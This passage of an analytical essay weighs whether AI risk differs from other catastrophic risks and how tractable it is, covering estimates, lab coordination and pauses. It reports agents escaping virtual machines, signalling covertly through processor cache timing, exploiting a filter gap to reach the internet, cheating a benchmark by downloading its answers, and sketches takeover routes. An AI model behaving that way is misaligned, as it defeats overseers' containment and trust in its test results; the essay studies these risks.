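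The response to ozone depletion is a good precedent for correcting course. As Chin recounts, scientists warned in 1974 that chemicals in refrigerators and air conditioners might be destroying the ozone layer, and in 1987 governments signed a treaty to phase them out.

Thirteen years may be too long if institutions are losing their ability to respond. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) models institutions that lose 8% of their capacity a year as they come to rely on AI, and tests rates from 3% to 15%. If the loss compounds, an institution would have about two-thirds of its capacity left after 13 years at the lowest rate, one-third at 8% and one-eighth at the highest. The 8% is an assumption drawn from studies of outsourcing and of people who rely on AI, not a measurement of governments. Even so, the range shows that a gradual decline could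 still be too fast for institutions to respond in time.

Gradual harms are also easier to miss. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) argues that people find it easier to imagine one catastrophic event than harm from repeated everyday use, though it offers its scenario as an illustration, not as evidence.

Jedlička's examples only partly support his criticism. He accepts that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and their economy still needed workers. Strikes would have much less force once employers could do without workers. Resistance also does not guarantee correction, since a revolt might trigger the collapse of a fragile society. His criticism does show that neither gradual account can simply extend present trends. But it gives little reason to wait, because people can resist more effectively while institutions still depend on them.

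### What evidence would favour each route

The accumulative hypothesis is hard to refute as it stands. Kasirzadeh's diagram of the path to catastrophe includes temporary recoveries, and she leaves the critical thresholds to later research, so a crisis, a recovery and a decade of calm could all be consistent with the hypothesis. To the objection that her model is too complex to be useful, she replies that the complexity is realistic and calls for better monitoring and simulations. Monitoring could test the hypothesis, but simulations can only show what follows from their assumptions.

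The decisive hypothesis is also hard to test. *Why They Disagree* (2025) describes the investor Marc Andreessen's view that arguments about AI destroying humanity are unfalsifiable speculation. If a dangerous system would hide its intentions until it was strong enough to win, years without a takeover attempt are only weak evidence against the hypothesis. Researchers could still check some consequences of both hypotheses before a catastrophe.

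If harms are accumulating, societies should take longer to recover from similar shocks as they rely more on AI, and failures should spread to other sectors more often. For example, hospitals that use AI heavily should take longer to recover from a network outage than similar hospitals that use it less. If they recovered faster, that would be evidence against accumulating harm, at least for hospitals.

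The decisive hypothesis would gain support if one system became far more capable than the rest, acquired money or computing power without permission and hid this from its developers. It would lose support if evidence showed that no system could accomplish much without human help, or that rivals and defenders quickly matched each advance.

Signs of gradual disempowerment could appear even while services were improving. Government policy would follow public opinion less closely as taxes on wages supplied less of the government's revenue, and the change would persist after elections. If a small group of owners and officials kept firm control throughout, the pattern would suggest concentration of power instead. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring human influence directly in each area of society.

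*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for disempowerment on a smaller scale, in real conversations with AI models. It counts deference to AI as disempowering only when it has effects such as a distorted picture of reality or value judgements that are not really the person's own. Such effects could contribute to Kulveit's scenario if teams of people and AI outcompeted people working without AI, despite producing work that those people would reject. But the conversations can show only what happens to individuals, not whether institutions still depend on people.

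Dependence is probably the easiest of these to measure. A city could switch off the AI in one service for a day each year, with human staff standing by, and record how long the staff took to restore normal service. If that time rose from year to year, the city would know it was becoming more vulnerable, even if its AI had never failed.

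## Whether AI differs in kind from other catastrophic risks

A city that practised running its services without AI would be better prepared for both an AI takeover and an ordinary computer fault. If most precautions against an AI catastrophe are this familiar, planners can treat AI much like any other hazard. Some researchers think that would be a mistake because AI differs from other hazards in kind as well as in size.

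Yudkowsky (2008), in *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, gave an early version of the argument and warned that people are too quick to think they understand AI. The philosopher Toby Ord gave another in his 2020 book *The Precipice*, in pages that the online post *The best way so far to explain AI risk* reproduces. With later additions, the case comes to five claims:

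- AI systems can pursue goals and adapt to countermeasures.
- They can do harm through other hazards, such as pathogens and cyberattacks.
- The same systems bring benefits and may reduce other risks.
- There are no past AI catastrophes from which to estimate how often they happen.
- People may get no second attempt.

A claim shows that AI differs in kind from other hazards only if it is true of AI, false of the others, and relevant to how people protect themselves.

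### Goals and countermeasures

Unlike an asteroid, an AI agent might change its behavior in response to people's preparations to stop it. Ord argues that people control the planet's future because of their mental abilities, and that a system with greater abilities and different aims could take that control from them. Such a system would have a reason to resist being switched off, and it would not need robots, because it could copy itself across the internet and persuade or pay people to help. In a draft of his chapter, Yudkowsky (2006) advises designers to assume that a hostile system would have unlimited power, and he considers a design wrong if it would hurt people under that assumption.

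Pathogens also adapt to countermeasures. Bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics, and viruses evolve to escape immunity. But evolution has no foresight, so a virus can't prepare for a vaccine that is still in the laboratory or stay harmless until it has reached every country.

A human enemy can plan ahead in both ways. In 1944 the Allies misled German commanders about where they would land in France, and the deception worked partly because the Allies anticipated how the Germans would interpret the evidence. Armies and police forces have long experience of such opponents, and some of their methods apply to AI. For example, a rule that two people must approve a dangerous order would limit what an AI system could do by deceiving one of them.

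Deterrence may carry over less well to AI. It works on leaders who fear losing their lives or their countries, and a program with many copies might have nothing comparable to lose. However, a developer can rerun an AI system in thousands of invented situations or retrain it, which no general can do to an enemy.

In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had taken actions nobody intended, sometimes by working around a restriction instead of stopping. These incidents show that an agent can get past a control without anyone telling it to, which no pathogen does deliberately. They don't show that the agents had lasting aims of their own, since too much persistence at an assigned task could produce the same behaviour.

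Security planners often express risk as threat × vulnerability × consequence, where the threat is usually an enemy. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) describes how threat and vulnerability may merge with highly autonomous AI, because a weakness in oversight could turn the system itself into the threat. Mutinies and military coups pose a similar problem, but it would be new for a piece of equipment to pose it.

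### Acting through other hazards

*Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) compares AI with asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, wrote it for the US Department of Homeland Security after Congress ordered an assessment of these six hazards. They call AI "fundamentally different" from the other five because it has no physical effect of its own. An asteroid hits the ground and a pathogen makes people ill, but AI does harm by changing what people and machines do.

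Their nuclear examples show how this could happen. They consider it least likely that a badly designed system would launch a weapon by itself. They think it more likely that an AI system would wrongly report an incoming attack and a leader would order retaliation. A government might also start a war because it trusted too much in AI meant to find all of its enemy's weapons.

In biology and chemistry, AI could spread knowledge that used to stay in supervised laboratories. Willis and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers rewarded a drug-discovery model for toxicity, and it proposed possible chemical weapons instead of drugs. The experiment produced only designs. Making the molecules is a further barrier, which gives governments another place to intervene.

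Ord concludes from AI's ability to work in these ways that a hostile system would have many routes to power. Willis and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion, that AI mainly amplifies risks that already exist. They think that whether disruption by AI becomes a global catastrophe will depend on the weaknesses and connections of the systems it disrupts, not on revolutionary abilities of AI's own.

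War is the closest comparison to AI, since armies have long used hunger and disease as weapons. Climate change also does much of its damage through other hazards, such as floods, failed harvests and the spread of infections, but it does not change course in response to a sea wall. An army looks for ways around defences, and an AI agent might too. The ability to cause harm through other hazards therefore matters most in a system that also pursues goals.

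Willis and colleagues list ways to respond to and recover from each of the other hazards, but for AI they enter "not applicable" because the possible paths to catastrophe are too uncertain. This is hard to reconcile with their own account. If AI does harm mainly by contributing to pandemics, wars and blackouts, then vaccines, food stocks and repair crews should help whatever the cause. Recovery planning would be much harder only if an AI system were still working against the survivors.

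### Benefits and net risk

Unlike asteroids, AI brings many benefits, so Willis and colleagues recommend looking at its net risk, which is the risk that remains after counting the benefits and taking precautions. They mention that AI could help develop vaccines, track asteroids and find responses to climate change.

Suppose, as an invented example, that all other hazards together carry a 6% chance of global catastrophe this century, and that AI reduces this to 4%. If AI adds a 3% risk of its own, the total rises to about 7%. If it adds only 1%, the total falls to about 5%. But these totals treat all catastrophes as equally bad. If AI's 1% were a risk of extinction, and people would recover from the other catastrophes, the world with AI could still be worse off despite its lower total risk.

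Many dangerous technologies also have benefits. The research that could help someone engineer a pathogen also produces vaccines, and people burn fossil fuels because they need energy. Willis and colleagues apply the idea of net risk to pandemics and climate change as well as to AI. AI may be unusual in how many other risks it could reduce, but that would make it different only in degree.

### No record of past cases

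Geologists have identified 47 supereruptions, the largest kind of volcanic eruption. From such records, Willis and colleagues estimate the yearly probability of a supereruption at 6.7 in 100,000, or about 1 in 150 per century. Nobody can do a similar calculation for AI, and Yudkowsky names the lack of data as one reason people misjudge the risk.

Some of the other hazards have the same problem. No two nuclear-armed countries have fought a nuclear war, and Willis and colleagues found estimates of the chance of one this century ranging from negligible to over 80%. They report strong evidence that natural pandemics will become more common, but little evidence about deliberate ones. Even for asteroids, the post *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* points out that the models are imperfect guides to existential risk. We can know how often large asteroids hit the Earth without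 knowing whether anyone would survive.

Willis and colleagues put AI alone in a category of risks from new human activities that have not yet caused a catastrophe. Engineered pathogens would fit there too, but they classify those under pandemics. Nuclear weapons would have belonged there in 1946. The category therefore reflects how recently a technology appeared more than what kind of hazard it is.

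Evidence about AI risk may stay limited for longer than evidence about most other catastrophic risks. A supervolcano that erupts in a thousand years will work much like past ones, so old evidence remains useful. But developers replace AI models within months, and ten years of safe use might be weak evidence that a successor with new abilities is safe.

### No second attempt

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI rapidly improves itself far beyond human ability. The essay series *AI Risk and Opportunity* argues that people can't try several and keep the one that goes best, so they have to work out beforehand what to do.

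But that is true of any extinction. Hazards do differ in how well people can rehearse for them. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a harmless asteroid and changed its orbit, and a dangerous asteroid would obey the same physics. Governments can hold exercises for a nuclear war, but they can't know how frightened leaders would behave in a real one.

AI developers can rehearse with weaker models and in closed test environments, but Yudkowsky's chapter warns that a system may appear to work in one setting and fail in another. A system with aims of its own might also behave well only while it was too weak to do otherwise. Tests could then mislead developers in a way that a test of asteroid deflection could not. The claim is weaker for gradual routes to catastrophe, which might leave time to correct mistakes.

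### One feature or a combination

The table compares AI with four other hazards. The entries are rough judgements.

| Feature | Asteroid | Climate change | Engineered pandemic | Nuclear war | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pursues goals and anticipates defences | No | No | Only through the people behind it | Through the people fighting it | Possibly by itself |
| Can act through several other hazards | Hardly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
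| Comes from something useful | No | Yes | Yes | Partly, through nuclear power | Yes |
| Lacks a record of similar catastrophes | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hard to rehearse | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

None of the five features in the table is unique to AI. Nuclear war has a version of all five, so the combination is not clearly unique either. Almost any hazard becomes unique if the list of features is long enough. For example, an asteroid impact is the only one of these disasters whose timing astronomers might predict to the minute decades ahead.

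AI stands out in the first row because the technology itself might have the goals. In a war, people have the goals, and a warhead does nothing unless someone fires it. Arms control can therefore concentrate on a few governments, which want to survive. Removing every malicious user of AI would still leave the risk from the system itself.

The other features become more dangerous in a system that pursues goals. If people block one route to harm, the system can try another. People also have a reason to connect it to more of their equipment because it is useful, and its good behaviour in tests may not last. Without such goals, AI looks much more like biotechnology, which people can misuse to do great harm but which has no goals of its own. The case for a difference in kind therefore depends mainly on the first claim, that AI systems pursue goals, and this may be true of only some of them.

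### AI as a normal technology

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is the same kind of technology as electricity and the internet, which changed society profoundly but over decades and under human control.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish inventing a technology from using it. A laboratory may produce a better model in months, but hospitals and power companies adopt new tools slowly, especially where mistakes could kill people, which gives people time to find faults. They also distinguish a system's ability from its power. A system can affect the world only through the access it has, however clever it is, and people can limit that access. They doubt Bostrom's paperclip scenario, arguing that a system that misunderstood its instructions so badly would fail at small tasks long before anyone trusted it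 with large ones.

The Federation of American Scientists places the view that AI is a normal technology between the view that it is overhyped and the view that it will become an autonomous power. It says the main risks under the normal-technology view include unreliable systems, people trusting machines too much, and more people gaining dangerous abilities.

One objection is that slow adoption protects only those who adopt carefully. A hospital has to check that an AI system is reliable, but a criminal can try a hundred attacks and need only one to work. Competition can also make companies careless. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks, and competition between developers and between states ranked among the five most severe. Willis and colleagues give the older example of Knight Capital, an American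 trading firm that lost $440 million in one day in 2012 because of a fault in new software that nobody had found before it went live.

Some of the incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed happened during the companies' own tests, before customers had any chance to be cautious. The agents reached things that their developers had not meant them to reach, so people do not always decide how much access a system has. A defender of Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the companies found the problems, published them and tightened their controls, which is how engineers have made other technologies safer. That answer is reasonable while each failure does little damage, but it would not help if people could not recover from the first serious failure.

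Even if the normal-technology view is right, AI could still belong on a list of global catastrophic risks. Coal and oil are normal technologies that spread over many decades under human control, and they caused climate change.

### Could AI kill everyone?

In 2025 another RAND team studied whether AI could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, described it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, published in Scientific American. The team tested the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. It set aside lesser catastrophes and the question of whether AI would want to kill people, and examined three possible routes to extinction.

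- **Nuclear weapons:** Vermeer's team thinks extinction is unlikely even if AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads. The explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would be cataclysmic, but some people would probably survive.
- **Pathogens:** The team considers this a plausible route. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. A combination of pathogens could probably come closer to killing everyone, but the AI system would also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves.
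- **Climate change:** Extra carbon dioxide would not be enough, because people could move towards the poles. Much more powerful greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable, if an AI system had them manufactured in enormous quantities without being stopped.

The standard is demanding for a pathogen. To leave fewer than 3,000 survivors out of 8 billion people, a disease would have to kill about 99.99996% of them. A slightly lower death rate might still cause extinction, since 3,000 people scattered across the world might never find one another.

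Vermeer lists four things an AI system would have to do to cause human extinction: adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help while hiding its intentions, and keep running after society collapsed. He thinks the attempt would fail without all four, but that someone could plausibly build a system capable of them, perhaps unintentionally. He supports research on AI safety but opposes shutting down AI development, because people care about its benefits and the danger is highly uncertain.

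*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply from the Existential Risk Observatory, makes two main criticisms. The first is that there is no reason to expect a very capable system to keep to the three routes that the RAND team examined. The second is that the team should have assessed whether AI could take control. The reply argues that conquerors seldom kill everyone but show enough strength to end resistance, and that an AI system that had taken control could then cause extinction by any means and at any speed.

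The reply's example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed 1,150 people, about 0.01% of the Dutch population of 9 million, and led the Netherlands to surrender. The figure is misleading because the Dutch were also facing an army that had already invaded. In addition, most of them could expect to survive the surrender, and they might have fought on if they had expected extermination.

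The point about control is still sound, because a permanent takeover would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died, and a study of extinction alone misses that part of the risk. The criticism of the three routes is weaker, because the reply offers no other way of killing everyone, only ways of gaining control, such as manipulating people's beliefs or hiring them. Nobody can list every option open to a more intelligent opponent, but if the argument rests only on that, no evidence about particular weapons could count against it.

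RAND's results also help to show what AI would add to older hazards. Vermeer says that none of the team's extinction scenarios could happen by accident. Nothing directs a natural plague to the last isolated villages, and a nuclear war ends when the weapons run out or the fighters give up. To cause extinction, someone or something would have to continue the attack after society had collapsed. People could try, but they would need to survive their own attack long enough to finish it. An AI system that could maintain itself would not have that problem, so the study supports the view that independent pursuit of goals distinguishes AI from other risks.

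### What the estimates count

Published estimates of AI risk range from a small fraction of 1% to more than 20%, in large part because people were asked different questions.

| Assessment | Who made it | What counts | Period | Estimate for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | One philosopher | Existential catastrophe | 100 years | About 10% |
| Survey of machine-learning researchers, 2022 | 559 researchers | An "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as extinction | No limit | Median 5% |
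| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 2022 | Experts and practised forecasters | Extinction | This century | About 3% |
| Willis and colleagues, 2024 | A RAND team | Deaths, damage to ecosystems or society, and lost human capabilities | Mainly the next decade | None given |
| Saeri and colleagues, 2026 | 272 AI experts | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm | 2025 to 2030 | At least 10% for each of 18 risks |

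AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020) reports that Ord puts the risks from nuclear war and climate change at about 1 in 1,000 each, roughly a hundredth of his estimate for unaligned AI. These figures cover only extinction or irreversible collapse, and Ord considers disasters that kill billions much more likely. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* adds that he does not state precisely which catastrophes count as "unaligned AI". If an AI system that had escaped control released a pathogen, for example, the deaths could be counted under AI or under engineered pandemics, which he puts at about 3%.

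The tournament's 3% is the median for AI experts. Superforecasters, who are forecasters with strong records, gave about 0.4%. Both groups made their forecasts before ChatGPT came out, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest. A 2025 follow-up by the organisers found that both groups had underestimated how fast AI would improve, the superforecasters more so. This weakens any forecast that relied on slow progress, although someone who underestimated the speed of AI could still be right that it will not kill everyone.

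Saeri and colleagues ran a three-round Delphi study in late 2025, in which experts gave anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and could then revise their ratings. If governments and companies carried on as usual, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe within five years at 21.5% from dangerous AI capabilities and 21% from weapons and cyberattacks. With practical, affordable precautions, both estimates fell to about 12%. The study covered 24 risks, and their probabilities can't be added together because one disaster could involve several of them.

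These figures are alarmingly high compared with the others, but they use a very low threshold. Bostrom and Cirkovic's clear examples of a global catastrophe were 10 million deaths (ten times the threshold) or $10 trillion in losses (a hundred times the threshold). Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage in 2005, and few people would call it a global catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues point out that forecasting tournaments, which used a threshold of 800 million deaths, gave estimates of between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. Because the thresholds differ, both sets of estimates could be right. The Delphi study covers only AI, so it can't show whether AI is riskier than anything else.

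Willis and colleagues ask the same questions about each of the six hazards: how it could happen, what it would do, what could prevent it and how good the evidence is. They chose not to rank the hazards by probability. They argue that the evidence is too thin for some of them, and that a single scale would hide how differently the hazards arise. Not ranking them avoids false precision but makes it hard to decide how much to spend on each. They also assess AI somewhat inconsistently. One table lists the risk as increasing, but they write in the text that the uncertainties make any change difficult to determine with confidence.

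In 2024, they also found no compelling evidence that AI could take power from humanity within 30 years, and described such scenarios as thought exercises without an empirical basis. AI agents have since got around real restrictions, which provides some evidence for part of the idea, but those incidents are still far short of a takeover.

The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2026) takes a much narrower view. It covers climate change, ecological collapse, weapons of mass destruction, near-Earth asteroids and "AI in military decision-making". In effect, it treats AI only as something that makes war between countries more dangerous, not as a possible enemy. The foundation's threshold, the death of a tenth of humanity, may explain why the report leaves out fraud and job losses, but not why it leaves out an AI takeover, which could kill far more people than that.

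Researchers could compare the hazards more fairly by asking the same forecasters for the chance that each one kills 800 million people by a fixed date. The forecasters could answer twice, once assuming that AI stops improving and once assuming that it doesn't. The difference between the two totals would show how much risk they thought further progress in AI would add or remove, without anyone having to decide whether an AI-assisted pandemic counts as AI or as disease.

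## Whether AI risk is more tractable than other catastrophic risks

Even perfect estimates of each risk would not tell a government how to divide its money, because a large risk may be almost impossible to reduce and a small one cheap to remove. People who compare global problems therefore often score them on importance, tractability and neglectedness, a framework that the careers charity 80,000 Hours helped to popularise. Tractability is how much of a problem a given increase in resources would solve. Multiplying the three factors gives the good that one more dollar would do:

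good done / extra dollar = (good done / % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved / % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources / extra dollar)

The fractions on the right are importance, tractability and neglectedness, in that order. The table applies the formula to two invented problems that each receive an extra $1 million.

| | Problem A | Problem B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe this century | 10% | 1% |
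| Current spending | $200 million | $10 billion |
| Share of the problem that doubling the spending would solve | 2% | 20% |
| Increase in spending from an extra $1 million | 0.5% | 0.01% |
| Share of the problem that the extra $1 million solves | 0.01% | 0.002% |
| Fall in the chance of catastrophe, in percentage points | 0.001 | 0.00002 |

If problem A is ten times as important and 50 times as neglected as problem B, but B is ten times as tractable, the same money does 50 times as much good on A. Someone can therefore think that AI safety deserves far more money without thinking that AI risk is more tractable than other risks.

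The formula is better suited to setting research budgets than to deciding whether to hold back development. When an AI company postpones a dangerous training run, it mostly loses revenue and some of its lead over rivals, and a bigger safety budget will not necessarily make it willing to accept either loss.

### Technical and political tractability

A risk is technically tractable if people can find a way to make the hazard safe, and politically tractable if they will then use it. Asteroid impacts are relatively tractable in both senses, since NASA has already changed one asteroid's orbit and no industry profits from impacts. Climate change is mainly a political problem. Engineers know how to generate electricity without coal, but switching costs money and some countries and companies lose by it. A supereruption is a technical problem, because there is no known way to stop one, even though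 nobody would object to doing so.

It is uncertain whether researchers will find a reliable way to align advanced AI and whether developers will use it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) accepts that the company cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so during research it depends heavily on restricting what its models can reach. Even a reliable method would help only if developers used it. If there were a 60% chance that researchers find one in time and a 50% chance that every important developer then adopts it, the chance of success would be 30%. Progress on either problem would raise that chance.

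The technical and political halves of the problem also affect each other through the computing power that safeguards require. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the computing power needed for the company's new monitoring at roughly 20% of what the monitored models use when they run. A company under pressure might skip a safeguard that requires so much. If engineers cut the figure to 2%, the main effect of that technical advance might be political, because far fewer companies would have a reason to refuse the safeguard.

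### Reasons to think AI is unusually tractable

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it. He says the right choices can make the risks "very small", though never zero (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). When he published this in November 2026, Anthropic had postponed the first stage of training its next model until at least January to work on safety and security. People have no comparable way to postpone a volcanic eruption.

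Only a few companies would have to make the right choices to reduce AI risk, at least for now. The newsletter writer Alberto thinks in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, dominate progress and that others will struggle to catch up. Governments could also slow a developer by limiting its supply of advanced chips, since few manufacturers make them. By comparison, a government trying to cut carbon emissions has to change what almost every household and business does.

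Developers can also study a model by rerunning it thousands of times, which no one can do with the climate. Amodei calls today's models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he believes even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers spent it on alignment.

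AI may do much of this work itself. OpenAI expects models to soon drive most security work, including defence against other models, and it already uses agents to attack its own training environments. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that some of these agents escaped from the virtual machines meant to hold them. Others found that they could pass messages by manipulating data in a processor's cache and timing how long it took to load. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and added checks for models that try to collaborate.

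If AI makes safety research cheaper, each dollar buys more of it, which raises tractability as the formula defines it. The gain depends on whether people can trust the results. It is easy to confirm that an agent has escaped a virtual machine, but much harder to check one AI system's claim that another has good intentions. As AI becomes better at safety research, engineers also have more capable systems to contain.

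### Reasons for doubt

The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. He agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice, but doubts whether careful operations and moderate caution would be enough for much more capable ones. That seems fair, because the fact that people build a technology shows that they could decline to build it, but not that they know how to build it safely.

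It also does not show that they are free to decline. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The programmer Simon Willison (2026) puts the number of signatories at 1,324 and quotes their request that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

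They also said that competition was too intense for any laboratory to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma in game theory. Suppose two companies each score 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 4 and the other scores 0. Each company scores higher by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race and score 1 instead of 3.

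These scores may be too pessimistic, because a company that wins a race to an uncontrollable system also suffers the catastrophe. If that danger lowers the score for racing alone from 4 to 2, each company would prefer to slow down if it trusted the other to do the same, and would race only if it did not. Assuring each company that the other will slow down would then help more than punishing companies that race. Which scores are more accurate depends partly on how dangerous the companies' leaders believe the race is, so better evidence about the danger could make cooperation easier.

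American competition law is another obstacle. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) argues that AI companies could reduce catastrophic risks by testing models jointly, sharing information and pooling resources, but that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter them. Legislatures can change such laws, so this obstacle is more tractable than the rivalry between companies.

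The benefits of continuing to develop AI are also very large. Gruetzemacher (2018), in *Rethinking AI Strategy and Policy as Entangled Super Wicked Problems*, expected that people would be unlikely to accept a delay because the forerunners of artificial general intelligence would improve their lives so much. Governments see strategic benefits too. After talks with China's president, Xi Jinping, in September 2026, President Trump agreed to share information about AI dangers. He then ruled out "putting on brakes", according to Arab News' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. By Alberto's account, Xi dismissed Amodei's call for a slowdown as a "Cold War playbook".

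Any agreement to slow down would need a way to check that companies kept it, and "slowing down" is hard to define. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) notes that Anthropic continued smaller research projects during its delay, which Amodei expected to make up some of the lost time. A rival could not easily tell from outside how much Anthropic had slowed. Amodei proposes giving independent evaluators the same access as employees, so that they can see training as it happens. They would still need access to every company that mattered, including companies in countries that do not trust one another.

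Time may also be short. In September Amodei warned that within six to twelve months, misaligned agents could create lasting networks of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. More money can hire more researchers, but they cannot gain several years of experience with a new kind of system in a few months. Anthropic now plans to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models. Amodei calls this a small first step.

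Some models also recognise tests. In September 2026, OpenAI asked an agent to identify a person from clues in a blog post. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* reports that the agent's search tool returned irrelevant results, and that the agent worked out that the question might come from BrowseComp, a published test of skill in finding information. It downloaded the test's questions and scoring program from a stored copy of the web and looked for the answer there. The agent cheated, but this doesn't show that it wanted to deceive anyone about its aims. However, a model that can tell a test from real work could behave differently in each, which would weaken the argument that models are easy to study.

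### What OpenAI could stop by itself

OpenAI soon had trouble stopping the same agent. It was supposed to have no access to the live internet, but on 20 September it found a gap in the filter that controlled which addresses it could look up, and used it to reach a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system detected this and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it did not. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, staff were confused about whether to stop it and shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later.

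OpenAI then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any other use of them with tools. It restarted training on 1 October, without live internet access, and said it would never resume training the model involved. It has since built a central control system that can halt a job within 35 seconds of an order, whether or not the job responds.

The pause supports the claim that AI risk is tractable in some ways. One company stopped its most dangerous work within days, without a new law or the consent of any rival. It also found the faulty filter and could test whether the repair worked. Companies had already planned for such pauses in their safety policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that these policies share a commitment to halt development if worrying abilities appear before the safeguards are ready.

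The delays at OpenAI and Anthropic are also evidence against the simplest version of the prisoner's dilemma. Two months after the signatories said that slowing down alone would be too damaging for anyone, OpenAI did so, and Anthropic followed in November with a delay of at least six weeks. But both delays were short compared with the year or two that Amodei wanted. A company might accept an eleven-day delay to fix a fault and still refuse a year-long one while its rivals carried on.

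OpenAI's pause of some training in August did not bind other developers. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic said its own guardrails prevented the misbehaviour that might make such a pause necessary. Anthropic may have been right about its models, but every developer could make the same claim. A pause at OpenAI also does not delay other developers' models, including open-weight ones.

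OpenAI's fix for the containment is clearer than its fix for the model's behaviour. The training signal had correctly penalised what the agent did, and the agent did it anyway. Cutting off internet access makes such behaviour less dangerous during training, but customers want agents that can browse, send email and buy things, so OpenAI has to rely more on alignment once it releases a model.

OpenAI also decided when to end the pause. It said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again in future. Nobody outside the company could have extended the pause if they thought the safeguards inadequate.

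### Unanimous, majority and local strategies

Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter sorts strategies for reducing risk by how many people have to cooperate:

- A unanimous strategy fails if even one person or small group refuses to go along with it.
- A majority strategy needs most members of some existing group, such as a parliament or an electorate, but not all of them.
- A local strategy needs one team with enough talent, money and determination for a specific task.

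Yudkowsky considers unanimous strategies, which need everyone to cooperate, unworkable. Majority strategies, which need most people to cooperate, sometimes succeed, but they take years of enormous effort and some luck. They look easier than they are because history books mostly record the movements that won. He usually prefers local strategies because raising $100 million is much easier than changing world politics.

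A promise by every developer never to train a certain kind of model would be a unanimous strategy. A law requiring safety tests would be a majority strategy in the country that passed it, even though it applied to everyone there, because police and courts can deal with the minority who object. Amodei similarly says that voluntary measures are not enough and that only a law can ensure widespread compliance. OpenAI's pause was a local strategy. It worked for controlling OpenAI's models, but a local strategy can make the whole world safe only if its results also protect people from other developers' models. A cheap alignment method that anyone could copy might do that, but repairs to one company's network would not.

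Strategies that require every developer to comply quickly become harder as the number of developers grows. If each of n developers complies with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that all of them comply is pⁿ. At p = 0.95, this is 77% for 5 developers but only 8% for 50. For a 95% chance that all 50 comply, each would have to comply with a probability of about 99.9%. The probability also falls over time. If each developer has a 95% chance of complying in any one year, independently of other years, the chance that all 5 comply for five years is 0.95²⁵, or 28%.

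The independence assumption matters a lot because developers watch one another and are subject to some of the same laws. The next table shows how much the result could change if their choices were linked, with each developer's probability kept at 95%.

| Developers | All comply, if independent | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 90% | 95% |
| 5 | 77% | 75% | 95% |
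| 50 | 8% | 0% | 95% |

The highest figure applies if all developers break the rule on the same occasions, for instance because they all comply while a government inspectorate operates and all cheat if it closes. The lowest applies if violations overlap as little as possible. With two or five developers, no two would then ever break the rule together, but with 50 at least one would always be breaking it. Violations could be spread out in roughly this way if cheating were most profitable when everyone else was honest, since the one cheater would then take the whole market. The degree of overlap makes a modest difference to the figure with five developers, but largely determines it with 50. Shared enforcement could therefore do more than persuading each company to be slightly more reliable.

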